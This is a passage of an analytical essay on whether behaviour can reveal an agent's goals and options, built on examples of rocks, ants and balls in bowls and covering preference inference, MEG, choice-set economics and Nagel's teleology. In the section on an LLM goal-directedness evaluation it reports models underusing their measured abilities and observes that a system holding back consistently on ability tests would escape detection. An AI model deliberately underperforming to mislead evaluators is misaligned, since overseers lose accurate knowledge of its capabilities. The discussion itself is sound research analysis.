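But some of the programs in the universal prior are interpreters, which take a goal, work out the best action and output it. From outside, an interpreter with a goal loaded into it is just another device. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more bits than the agent's own description plus the interpreter. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, a goal-based description can never have an advantage of more than 500 bits over the best mechanical one, however sophisticated the system is. A 500-bit advantage would still be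 overwhelming, but the limit depends on the programming language, and in a language with a built-in planning command it might be only a few bits.

One remedy is a *speed prior*, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. A short program could play excellent go by searching every possible continuation, but it would be impractically slow. A device that plays quickly needs something like AlphaGo's long list of numbers, so the goal is again shorter than the mechanical description.

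However, Orseau and colleagues don't count the computation agents use for planning. They note that a speed prior might then make everything look like an agent, since it would penalise only devices for their computation. To compensate, they suggest penalising agents in some other way, for example by counting the length of each goal twice, so that a 10-bit goal would count as 20 bits and a 1,000-bit goal as 2,000.

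This is the penalty that Vaniver objected to. It counts against complicated goals, and it would affect a person with elaborate ambitions more than an ant that wants sugar. The correction may be sensible, but we can't determine from observing rocks, ants or people that the right factor is two rather than one and a half.

### What a system wants and how well it plans

Worley doubted the inference, used in the Intentional Agency Experiment, that a system lacks goal G if it passes over the best action for G. A system might want G but plan badly, so the inference requires an assumption about how the system operates, which is part of what the tester is trying to find out. Worley cited a theorem in Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, as an example of the kind of impossibility result that might be an obstacle.

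The theorem is about inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a *reward function* R, which measures how good each action is in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If the person's policy is π, the observer needs to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the entire policy.

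Any reward function R can fit any policy π if we choose a planner p with p(R) = π. Such a planner always exists, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. The ant's walk to the sugar is therefore consistent with wanting sugar, salt or rest, depending on which planner we assume it has.

Most people would respond by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and they find that three silly explanations are always among the simplest. For the ant, they are:

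- It wants nothing at all, and its planner would produce the same behaviour whatever it wanted.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these pairs takes only a few more bits than the policy. Any other correct pair also has to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language in which simple operations have short programs. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, someone could invent a language in which the favoured answer is written as just "0".

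The explanation in which the ant wants nothing describes a thing without a goal. So the theorem has the same implication as the interpreter argument. If we compare descriptions only by length, the shortest one with a goal can never be more than a fixed amount shorter than the shortest one without a goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. An ant that likes sugar and always chooses the best way to get it would behave the same in every situation as an ant that hates sugar and always chooses the worst way to avoid it. The first description is no shorter than the second. The rock that wanted to float and always failed is a simple example of the same problem.

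They go further and argue, though they have no proof, that the explanation a sensible person would give of human behaviour is *more* complex than the silly ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The silly explanations contain none of this, because they don't treat any of the behaviour as a mistake in the ordinary sense.

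### Replies to the theorem

Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that a very general impossibility theorem might rule out every theory of agency, but he thought this unlikely because people do recognise agency.

Armstrong and Mindermann explain that by concluding that, since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People don't learn these "normative assumptions" from observation. When we watch an ant approach sugar, for example, we hardly consider that it might hate sugar and have terrible judgement. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people's success is not evidence for a purely behavioural test, because people rely on these assumptions as well as the behaviour they see.

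Critics have replied that the same argument would show that Occam's razor is useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist could say that the universe began empty and that its only law is "then everything happened exactly as it did". This is barely longer than a description of the universe's history.

The conjecture about human behaviour also has a gap, because a sensible explanation may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. Suppose an ant's nervous system contains a representation of sugar and a procedure for getting to it. The shortest program for the ant's policy might then consist of that goal and that procedure. The silly explanations would be slightly longer, because they would need to add something to the same program. This seems a good objection to the claim that sensible explanations are much more complex, but it doesn't help with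 the ant that hates sugar, whose description is no longer than the ordinary one.

Another reply is to use more evidence, such as what people say they want. But speech is also behaviour, and the listener has to assume that the speaker is honest and self-aware. A better reason to think ants like sugar is that they evolved from ancestors that needed food, but this evidence doesn't come from watching the ant.

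How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what we want to know. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the theorem, notes that if two theories make exactly the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, but this is harmless as long as we only want predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that we often ascribe preferences in order to satisfy them. To help the ant, for example, we have to know whether to leave out more sugar or clear it away.

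Describing the ant as hating sugar is only a minor problem for telling an ant from a rock, because the ant has a goal about sugar whether it wants sugar or hates it. Describing the ant as wanting nothing is a bigger problem. That description fits the ant's behaviour as exactly as it fits the rock's, and judged by length alone, it is never much worse than the best alternative.

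## Why behaviour does not show what a system could have done

Comparing goals with mechanical descriptions did not settle whether a rock that chose only between rolling and floating was goal-directed, and deciding that it could only roll didn't help. Vaniver's action-set problem applies most directly to this case. We can call Vaniver's rock that can only roll the *ordinary rock*, and the one that could also float but always rolls the *gifted rock*.

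Suppose a tester has either the ordinary rock or the gifted rock and doesn't know which. She releases it on the side of the bowl n times. The ordinary rock rolls every time with probability 1, and so does the gifted rock, because it always decides to roll. By Bayes' rule, the tester should multiply her original odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1. If she began by thinking it 1,000 times more likely that she had the ordinary rock, she should still think so after a million rolls.

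The tester could watch every roll the rock would ever make, from every point in the bowl, and still not know whether it could have floated instead. Telling her that the rock wants to be at the bottom, if it wants anything, wouldn't help either.

### How mistakes reveal options

The argument works only if the gifted rock never floats by mistake. Suppose it does so once in every 100 trials on average. The probability that it rolls 300 times in a row is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, while the ordinary rock is certain to do so. A tester who started with even odds and saw 300 rolls in a row should think she is about 20 times more likely to have the ordinary rock than the gifted one. If she ever sees the rock float, she knows it is the gifted one.

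So a tester can learn a system's options from its behaviour only if the system sometimes errs. The number of rolls the tester needs to reach odds of 20 to 1 is roughly three divided by the error rate. That is 300 rolls for a rock that errs once in 100 trials, and three million for one that errs once in a million.

In practice the tester wouldn't know the error rate. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a gifted rock never errs, and otherwise considers every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that a gifted rock rolls n times in a row is then

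1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1),

which never falls below 1/2. Starting from even odds, she can therefore never get beyond odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the ordinary rock, however long she watches. What she can learn from a run of rolls depends on how likely she thought perfection was before she started.

Even varied behaviour does not by itself show that a system has several possible actions. Gietelink Oldenziel mentioned a rock balanced on a mountain peak, which might fall one way or another, and said we wouldn't credit it with possible actions. That seems right. If the rock falls north on some days and south on others, we learn that two things can happen to it, but we would need another reason to say that it can *do* two things. An ant that takes the twig nine times and the sand once shows that it can cross sand, but only because we already think of its walking as something it does.

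### A score that depends on the list

The same problem arises in formal measures of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues call theirs *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness. Under MEG, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict what the system does.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves left or right. To compute its MEG, we compare two ways of predicting its moves. The first is blind guessing, which gives each of the N listed actions a probability of 1/N. The second uses the goal. For every average payoff that some policy could earn, we take the most random policy that earns it. This gives a family of policies that covers every level of skill and assumes nothing else about the mouse.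 We then pick the member of the family that predicts the mouse best. For a single decision,

MEG = average of [ln(probability given by the best policy) − ln(1/N)],

where the average is over what the mouse actually does. If there are several decisions, we add up their contributions.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gets ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could put a minus sign in front of the score.)

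The score for one decision provably can't exceed ln N, and a system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only optimal one. A rock that always rolls therefore scores ln N if the goal is to reach the bottom of the bowl and rolling is the only listed action that achieves it.

| Actions the tester lists | Chance that a blind guess is right | MEG of a rock that rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | 1 | 0 |
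| Roll, float | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Roll, float, burrow, jump out, stay put, spin on the spot, climb to the rim, circle the bowl | 1/8 | 2.08 |

With two actions on the list, the rock scores the same as the perfect mouse. With eight, it scores three times as much as the perfect mouse and about eleven times as much as the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. The rock behaves the same way in every row, so its score depends only on the list.

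Repeating the trial makes the problem worse, because it multiplies the effect of whatever the tester assumed at the start about the rock's possible actions. If the model contains ten separate decisions to roll instead of float, the rock's score rises from 0.69 to 6.93, because each decision adds about 0.69. If rolling is the only listed action, the score stays at 0 however many times the rock rolls.

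The score also depends on what the unused actions would have achieved. Suppose we replace "burrow" with "slide", which gets the rock to the bottom as well as rolling does. The most random way to be sure of reaching the bottom is now to roll or slide with equal probability, so the predicted probability of rolling is only 1/2, and the score drops from 2.08 to 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues found something similar when they enlarged the target that a simulated agent had to reach on a grid. An optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. They explain that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. This is sensible if the agent could have followed the other policies, but the rock's score is higher for not burrowing even though nobody has checked that it could burrow.

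MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, including how finely the tester divides up the decisions, and say it is best thought of as the evidence that a set of variables provides. They add that nobody can compute it from observations alone, because the tester has to be able to run different policies in the system's environment and see what happens.

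For the rock, running a different policy would mean making it float. The tester could do this by hanging it from a thread above the bowl, and she would find that a floating rock doesn't reach the bottom. This is a valid measurement of P(bottom | do(float)), and she can use it to rank floating among the actions. But she lifted the rock herself, so the result doesn't show that the rock can float. An intervention can show an action's effect without showing that the system is able to perform the action.

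### The stone that craved cheese

One of the theorems about MEG seems to apply directly to rocks. If a system's decisions don't affect the things its supposed goal is about, its score for that goal is 0. For example, a mouse in a cage scores 0 for any goal about the phases of the moon, however regularly it moves. This is because every policy earns the same average payoff. The most random policy that earns it chooses actions uniformly at random, so the goal predicts the system's decisions no better than a guess.

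Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested this kind of definition with odd cases. In one, a stone replaces the mouse in the grid. Because the stone can't move, random and optimal behaviour are the same for it, and one might worry that it counts as craving cheese. They accept that the theorem may already rule this out, and it does if the model includes the fact that the stone can't move. But if the tester gives the stone the options "left", "right" and "stay", staying put does affect whether it gets the cheese. Of the three options, staying put and moving away both avoid the cheese, so the goal of *not* having cheese predicts "stay" with a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a blind guess. A stone that always stays put then scores ln 1.5, or 0.41, for that goal.

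In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse, a "black hole collector", ends up in it whether it goes left or right. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether this mouse affects its goal depends on how we set up the model. If we record only that the mouse is in the hole, its decisions make no difference and it scores 0. If we also record the direction it came from, a mouse that always goes left can get the maximum score for the goal of arriving that way.

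Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measurement reveals only how a system relates to the model someone is using to describe it. The stone example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The stone's inability to move is a fact about the stone, and a model that lets it move left and right is wrong. But the example does show that a tester couldn't be sure of this fact just by watching the stone sit there. They supply it themselves by stating that "the stone cannot move".

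### Fasting and starving

The same issue arises in economics with people, who clearly have both goals and options. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, compared a person who is fasting with one who is starving because there is no food. Neither eats, but a person is fasting only if they could have eaten, so two people can do the same thing all week when only one of them is fasting.

Sen proposed including the available options in the description of what people do. If someone chooses x from a set of options S, we can write it as x/S. If the set shrinks to T and she still ends up with x, she has done x/T, which is a different thing. In this notation, the gifted rock does roll/{roll, float} and the ordinary rock does roll/{roll}. The notation records the difference between the rocks, but an observer sees only that each one rolls.

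The standard theory of choice explains why unused options are so hard to detect from behaviour. One of its most common axioms, which Sen calls Property α, requires that if someone chooses x from a set, she also chooses x from any subset that contains x. Anyone who picks the best option on a fixed ranking satisfies this, so her behaviour wouldn't change if we secretly took away the options she doesn't use. The same is true of a gifted rock that can float but ranks being at the bottom above everything else. If we removed its ability to float, it would still roll downhill.

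Sen thought that real people often violate Property α, and his examples suggest how behaviour could reveal unused options. A man might read *The Times* when he is free to read any newspaper. If the government banned all the others, he might read one of those instead, or none if he couldn't get one. An observer who saw him drop *The Times* on the day of the ban would have good evidence that the other papers had been real options for him, even if he had never opened one before. But this works only for someone who cares about having options, or at least about why he has lost them. There is no obvious reason to expect an ant to care about either, and nobody expects a rock to.

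### Choices from an unknown menu

Economists who study shopping data often can't see which products a customer was choosing between. If few people buy a new fuel-efficient car, the rest may not value fuel efficiency, or they may never have heard of the car. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that, for a broad class of preferences, purchase data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

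Their proof turns a buyer who overlooks some products into one who considers everything. For a buyer who never notices certain cars, it rescales her preferences so that each car she does notice gives her a satisfaction between 0 and 1, keeping their order, and each car she overlooks gives her a satisfaction between −2 and −1. Having more money left over still raises her satisfaction with any car, but never enough to lift an overlooked car above one she notices. The new buyer therefore makes exactly the same purchases as the old one at every combination of prices and incomes.

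This result is very close to a theorem about Vaniver's rocks, since a rock that can't float behaves just like one that can float but dislikes it enough. The result is also stronger than the argument from repeated trials, because it covers what buyers would do at prices nobody has ever charged.

The ambiguity is harmless for Bhattacharya and Martin's purpose. They want to know how much money would make up for a change in prices, and the answer is the same for both buyers as long as the price change doesn't alter which products people consider. We can't ignore the ambiguity, because we want to know whether the rock had an alternative.

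They also prove that the ambiguity disappears if almost everyone would prefer the car to anything else once the payment for taking it was large enough. As the seller cuts the price past zero and pays people more and more to take the car, the share who take it approaches the share who had it among their options. If it levels off at 90%, the other 10% weren't considering the car.

The result assumes that people's options stay the same as the payments grow, which is hard to believe when a car dealer is handing out huge sums. It also assumes that everyone has a price. Purchase records cannot establish this, because no payment would persuade the buyer in the earlier proof to take the cars she ranks below −1. To use the method on a rock, we would need a reward that would make any rock float if it could. With ants, we could try putting sugar beyond the sand, but only if we already assume that they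 want sugar. We would then be inferring the options from a known goal, whereas MEG takes the options as known and measures how strongly behaviour points to a goal.

Other economists get further by making different assumptions. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, use repeated choices by the same household, such as its weekly purchases of breakfast cereal. A household that buys brands 1, 2 and 1 is probably choosing between two brands, and one that buys 1, 2 and 3 is probably choosing from more. They prove that three or more choices per household can be enough to recover how common each set of options is, along with how households choose from each set. (With eight brands there are 255 possible sets, so they also need either a longer record or some reason to think that only a few of the sets occur.)

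The proof assumes that each household's options stay the same, that its choices are otherwise independent from one week to the next, and that different sets of options lead to sufficiently different patterns of choice. It also assumes that a household has some chance of buying each brand among its options, which rules out perfect choosers. Aguiar and Kashaev explain that a brand that never appears in the data may be missing from every household's options or may always lose to another brand, and they exclude such cases by assumption. They credit the economist Daniel McFadden with observing that no finite amount of data can test this assumption, because a brand that nobody ever buys looks the same as one that people buy extremely rarely. The assumption is reasonable for cereal, since people get bored and shops run out. Applied to the rocks, it would mean assuming that the tester doesn't have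 the gifted rock.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes much less about the options, only that everyone has at least a certain number of them. Suppose five insurance policies exist and we know that a household had at least three to choose from. It must have preferred its choice to at least two others, so the policy it chose is among its three favourites. This tells us only part of its preferences, but it holds however the household came by its options. If the minimum is one, the method yields nothing, because a household with a single option might have ended up with the policy it liked least. We therefore have to know, before looking at the choices, that the household had an alternative.

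When they applied the method to car insurance, they found that more than three in four households must have been choosing from less than the full menu. So behaviour can sometimes show that an option was missing. They could infer this because they assumed that households' preferences fit a standard theory of attitudes to risk, and some of the choices made no sense under that theory if the whole menu was available. Similarly, if we were certain that an ant wanted sugar and knew the quickest route, but it kept taking a slower one, we could infer that the quick route wasn't open to it.

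A third approach is to find something that changes people's options without changing what they want. Patients who need kidney dialysis may go to a particular clinic because they like it or because no other clinic would take them. *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2022) shows that one can separate these explanations with one factor that affects only patients' preferences and another that affects only their options, and that both factors are necessary. Agarwal and Somaini found that clinics with more patients than usual are less likely to admit new ones, and that patients travel further when the clinics near them are busy. This evidence is convincing because a full clinic turns people away but presumably doesn't change what they want. We base that assumption on how clinics work, not on the record of where patients went.

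The simplest approach is to count only the options people have already chosen. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) uses a person's past choices as a working list of options, and some related studies add the choices of similar people. For our two cases this gives the answer most people would want. The rock's list is {roll}, and the list of an ant that has used all three routes is {twig, stone, sand}. But such a list is meant for estimating preferences, which doesn't require it to be complete. The gifted rock's list would also be {roll}. Adding the choices of similar systems would help if some other gifted rock had floated, but we would have to decide which rocks were similar, and we couldn't do that from their behaviour, since they all roll.

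### Testing ability first

A tester who can run experiments doesn't have to wait for a system to reveal its options. She can first test what it is able to do, and then check whether it uses those abilities when they would serve the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

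GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

A score of 0 means that the system does no better than chance, and 1 means that it makes full use of its abilities. Even a weak system can therefore score 1.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could take as many noisy measurements as it liked. To test its ability separately, Everitt and colleagues also asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then used its errors on that easier task to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building.

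For example, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model can measure blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random divided by its possible gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models that newer systems have since overtaken. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Encouragement to "really go for it", tried on only one model, improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

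This method improves on watching alone. When a model measures a block once, we can say that it could have measured it again, because it did so in the other test. The method can also distinguish systems that perform equally well. Two of OpenAI's models were nearly perfect at building a tower as instructed, but they did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so they got lower scores for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models got worse as they worked with longer text, and found that this didn't explain the drop in measuring.

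The method relies on the separate tests to reveal everything a system can do. Everitt and colleagues call it a critical assumption that small tasks take less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model also underperforms on the small tasks, the tester will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. A score above 1 would expose such a mistake, but a system that held back consistently would never produce one. A tester who sees a system do something once knows that it can, at least in those circumstances, but can't rule out abilities it never shows. For example, if a rock could float but rolled in every ability test, the tester would wrongly record that it can't float.

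Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could in theory handle their cheese-craving stone, since the best performance the stone's abilities allow would be very limited. But the formula's result can depend on which actions we include. Suppose we test the ordinary rock and find that it can only roll. If it scores 1 for reaching the bottom and 0 otherwise, its actual performance is 1, and so is the best its abilities allow. If we include only rolling, random performance is also 1, and GD is 0/0, which is undefined. If we also include floating, random performance is 1/2 and GD is 1, which makes the rock fully goal-directed. The undefined result seems better, because a system with no alternatives gives us nothing to assess. But to get it, we have to exclude floating because we have never seen the rock float.

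At first, the ant is an easier case than the rock. If we put the ant where the only way to the sugar is across sand, and it crosses, we can add crossing sand to the list of things it can do. If it later takes the twig with the sand in plain view, we have some reason to say that it could have crossed the sand instead.

The rock can build up a list like this too. It rolls left when set down on the right-hand side of the bowl, rolls right when set down on the left-hand side, and stays where it is when set down at the bottom. It has done three different things, and if doing a thing once proves the ability to do it, the rock can do all three. Every time we put it on the right-hand side, it rolls left, which is the only one of the three that takes it to the bottom, so it scores 1.

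We could count an ability only if the system has shown it in the same situation. The rock has never rolled right from the right-hand side, so this rule would remove its extra options, but it might also rule out the ant's. We saw the ant cross the sand when there was no twig, which is a different situation from having both routes available. Even if it sometimes takes the sand when the twig is there, it may have been hungrier on those days, or a breeze may have carried the smell of sugar from that side. If every detail of the ant and its surroundings must be the same, we may never see it do two different things.

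## Pushing and blocking: the ball in the bowl

An older approach needs no list of options. We change the situation and see whether the ant still ends up in the same place, rather than waiting for it to behave differently in the same situation. If we push it off course or block its path and it still gets to the sugar, this seems to be evidence that it is after the sugar, whatever else it could have done.

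### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1890, the American psychologist William James (1918) compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly straight to a nearby magnet, and Romeo heads straight for Juliet if nothing is in his way. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never pass round its edge, whereas if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way to reach her. James wrote that for the filings "the path is fixed", and it is an accident whether it leads to the magnet, while Romeo's goal is fixed and his path can vary indefinitely.

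He also compares air bubbles with a frog, both at the bottom of a pail of water. If we turn a jar full of water upside down over them, the bubbles rise and stay trapped under the glass. The frog also swims up and hits the glass, but then it explores until it finds its way back down and out under the rim.

James took the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind, which is a stronger claim than a test of goals needs. His own examples make it doubtful. When experimenters put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot, and if that foot had been amputated, it often used the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, two earlier writers whom James discusses, argued that a mere mechanism would only have waved the stump. Yet James also reports that the movements of a frog with a spinal cord but no brain are almost as regular as those of a jumping jack. So an animal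 may switch to other means without any thought of the end. This doubt matters less for the ant, which could have a goal without having a mind in James's sense. We only need to know whether switching to other means distinguishes things like the frog from things like the bubbles.

### Torpedoes and feedback

By the 1940s some machines could also correct their course. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) explained such behaviour by *negative feedback*, in which an object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next and holds back movements that would overshoot. A torpedo that steers towards its target works this way, but a clock doesn't, because its hands move in an orderly way without approaching any final condition. A gun doesn't either, because someone can deliberately fire it at random.

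A ball in a bowl of syrup does well by this standard, since its velocity is v = −kx, where x is the distance it still has to go. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball only because they impose an earlier requirement, that purposeful behaviour must be *active*, meaning that the object supplies the energy itself. They class a thrown object as passive, and the ball presumably is too, since its energy comes from whoever lifted it up the side. But they also class a bird's soaring as passive, because the bird uses energy from outside itself, even though a hawk soaring over a field looking for mice seems to have a goal.

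### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers then tried to define goal-directedness by patterns of behaviour of this kind. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite contributed the idea of *plasticity*, or many routes to one end, which Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, traces to 1947 and still uses as the basis for a definition. Gerd Sommerhoff wanted an account in 1950 that would cover people, simpler organisms and machines alike. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, developed this approach and paired plasticity with *persistence*. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines the two roughly as follows:

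- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, when something within a certain range disturbs it, it makes compensating changes that keep it on its way to the outcome.

A disturbance here is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system didn't compensate. Nagel's main example was the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. Drinking raises the proportion and sweating lowers it. The kidneys then remove water faster or slower, the muscles adjust how much they release, and the proportion returns to normal.

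Now take the ball in syrup, with k = 0.5 per second as before. We release it 10 cm east of the lowest point and, two seconds later, shove it to a point 8 cm west. The force on it now points east, and ten seconds after the shove it is about half a millimetre from the bottom. It would also have got there from the north or after five shoves, so it is both plastic and persistent with respect to reaching the bottom.

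The definitions are about systems, so they can apply to the ball and the bowl together. The compensating change then comes from within the system, even if the slope, not the ball, causes it. The kidneys also need the rest of the body to make compensating changes.

The test does exclude some lifeless things. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, give the example of a thrown ball, which doesn't return to its original path after a gust of wind. But the result depends on the outcome we choose. The ball isn't persistent with respect to its original path or landing spot, but it is with respect to reaching the ground, because it will come down wherever the wind blows it. Likewise, James's filings fail the test if the outcome is touching the magnet, but pass if it is being as close to the magnet as the card allows. The problem of complicated goals therefore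 affects this test too, although these goals are quite simple.

Nagel knew that a ball in a bowl would count as plastic and persistent. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* quotes his admission that plasticity and persistence occur in "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium, so that calling something goal-directed would distinguish it from little else. One response is that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because there are surely undiscovered forms of life whose goals interest nobody, and because caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

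### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's own solution was to add a condition, taken from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the condition "somewhat obscure", but it is clearly meant to exclude cases where simple physical law fully explains the behaviour, such as a marble rolling down the side of a bowl.

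To apply it to the ball, we ask whether the disturbance and the correction can vary separately. The disturbance is the ball's displacement x from the lowest point, and the correction is the force that pulls it back. For a ball of mass m in a bowl whose inner surface is part of a sphere of radius R, the force along the slope is

F = −mgx/R,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 100-gram ball and a radius of 50 cm, the force is about 0.1 newtons when the ball is 5 cm out and 0.2 newtons when it is 10 cm out. The ball can't be 5 cm out and have a force of 0.2 newtons pulling it back, or no force at all. Displacement fixes the force, so the variables aren't independent and the ball fails.

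Another example is a thermostat that switches on the boiler when the room falls below 19°C. The laws of nature allow a room to be at 15°C with the boiler off, or at 25°C with it on. The temperature and the boiler's state seem independent, so the thermostat passes the test.

But this is true only while the thermostat isn't working. Once it's connected properly, the boiler always runs when the room is at 15°C. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised this objection, and it applies to every goal-directed system that works. If corrections reliably match disturbances, the two don't vary independently. The condition then excludes the thermostat and the kidneys along with the ball.

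Nagel replied that the variables need only be independent apart from the link that the system creates. His example was the governor on a steam engine, a device with spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Similarly, if we cut the thermostat's wire, the room still has a temperature and the boiler still works, but neither depends on the other.

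Bedau points out that we can disconnect a ball from its bowl too, by smashing the bowl or slicing off its sides. We can also change the correcting force without destroying it. If we replace the bowl with a shallower one of radius 1 metre, the force at 5 cm drops from 0.1 to 0.05 newtons. So the point holds even if a defender of Nagel objects that smashing the bowl destroys the force, whereas cutting the wire leaves the boiler intact. Gravity determines the force only for a given shape of bowl, just as physics determines what the boiler does only for a given wiring. The link between displacement and force therefore also depends on how the system is built, and the ball seems to pass Nagel's revised condition.

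Letting laws of nature decide what is goal-directed raises another difficulty. If only the known laws count, discovering a new one could take away an ant's goal, which would be odd. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, explains that Nagel did mean the known laws and was content with this. Nagel had already observed in 1961 that people before Newton regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed, and that these were reclassified as physics improved.

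Even if the condition worked, applying it would require more than observing behaviour. A tester who pushes the ball and warms the room sees a disturbance followed by a correction in both cases. She has to look at how each system works to learn that a slope returns the ball and a wire helps correct the temperature. This is close to Vaniver's suggestion that people tell rocks from ants by what they know about physics and machinery.

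### Complexity and value

Perhaps the ball is too simple to be goal-directed. Bedau considers several other conditions that might exclude it and argues that each one either counts something absurd as goal-directed or excludes something that really is.

| Proposed condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
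| At least two independent forces restore the system | Admits a steel pendulum above a magnet |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the blood |
| The link between disturbance and correction is indirect | Admits a pendulum with enough added machinery |

For the last of these, he imagines a pendulum hanging from a rubber band over an electromagnet. A mechanism sets the temperature, and so the band's length, according to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal links are very indirect, but he thinks the pendulum still has no goal.

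Bedau concludes that the ball isn't goal-directed because its behaviour lacks value. A woodpecker benefits from searching for grubs, but a marble can return to the bottom of a bowl without benefiting anything. He then imagines an animal whose balance organ consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movements now help the animal stay upright, so they are part of something goal-directed. The same is true if a person uses a marble in a bowl to measure whether a surface is steady. Placing the marble in a larger and more complicated system wouldn't be enough by itself, because a solar system can be very complicated without having goals.

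This account gives the ordinary answer about the rock and the ant, since sugar is good for ants and low ground isn't good for rocks. It also excludes the vortex that forms when a bath drains. The vortex needs a supply of water to continue, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a vortex has no interests of its own. An ant that heads for poisoned sugar is a harder case, because it seems as goal-directed as any other ant even though this sugar is bad for it. The benefit would have to come from the ant's general habit of seeking sugar.

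But appealing to value doesn't fix the test, because the marble in the balance organ and the marble in an ordinary bowl respond identically to every push. If only one of them is part of a goal-directed system, pushing them can't show which one it is.

Bedau's argument also relies heavily on us agreeing that pendulums and marbles have no goals. Okasha observes that Nagel, like the biologist Ernst Mayr, assumed he already knew which things were goal-directed and tested his definition against those cases. Okasha doubts that this confidence is justified. If it isn't, we could accept that the ball in the bowl has a goal.

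### Balls guided by fields

McShea and Babcock do accept it. In their view, which they call field theory, a larger physical structure, or field, surrounds goal-directed things and guides them wherever they are within it. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea 2023) gives the example of a bacterium that swims towards food. It can start anywhere in the region where the food concentration rises, and if a grain of sand knocks it sideways, it can recover as long as it stays in that region. Its internal machinery lets it detect the food and swim, but the information about where the food is comes only from outside.

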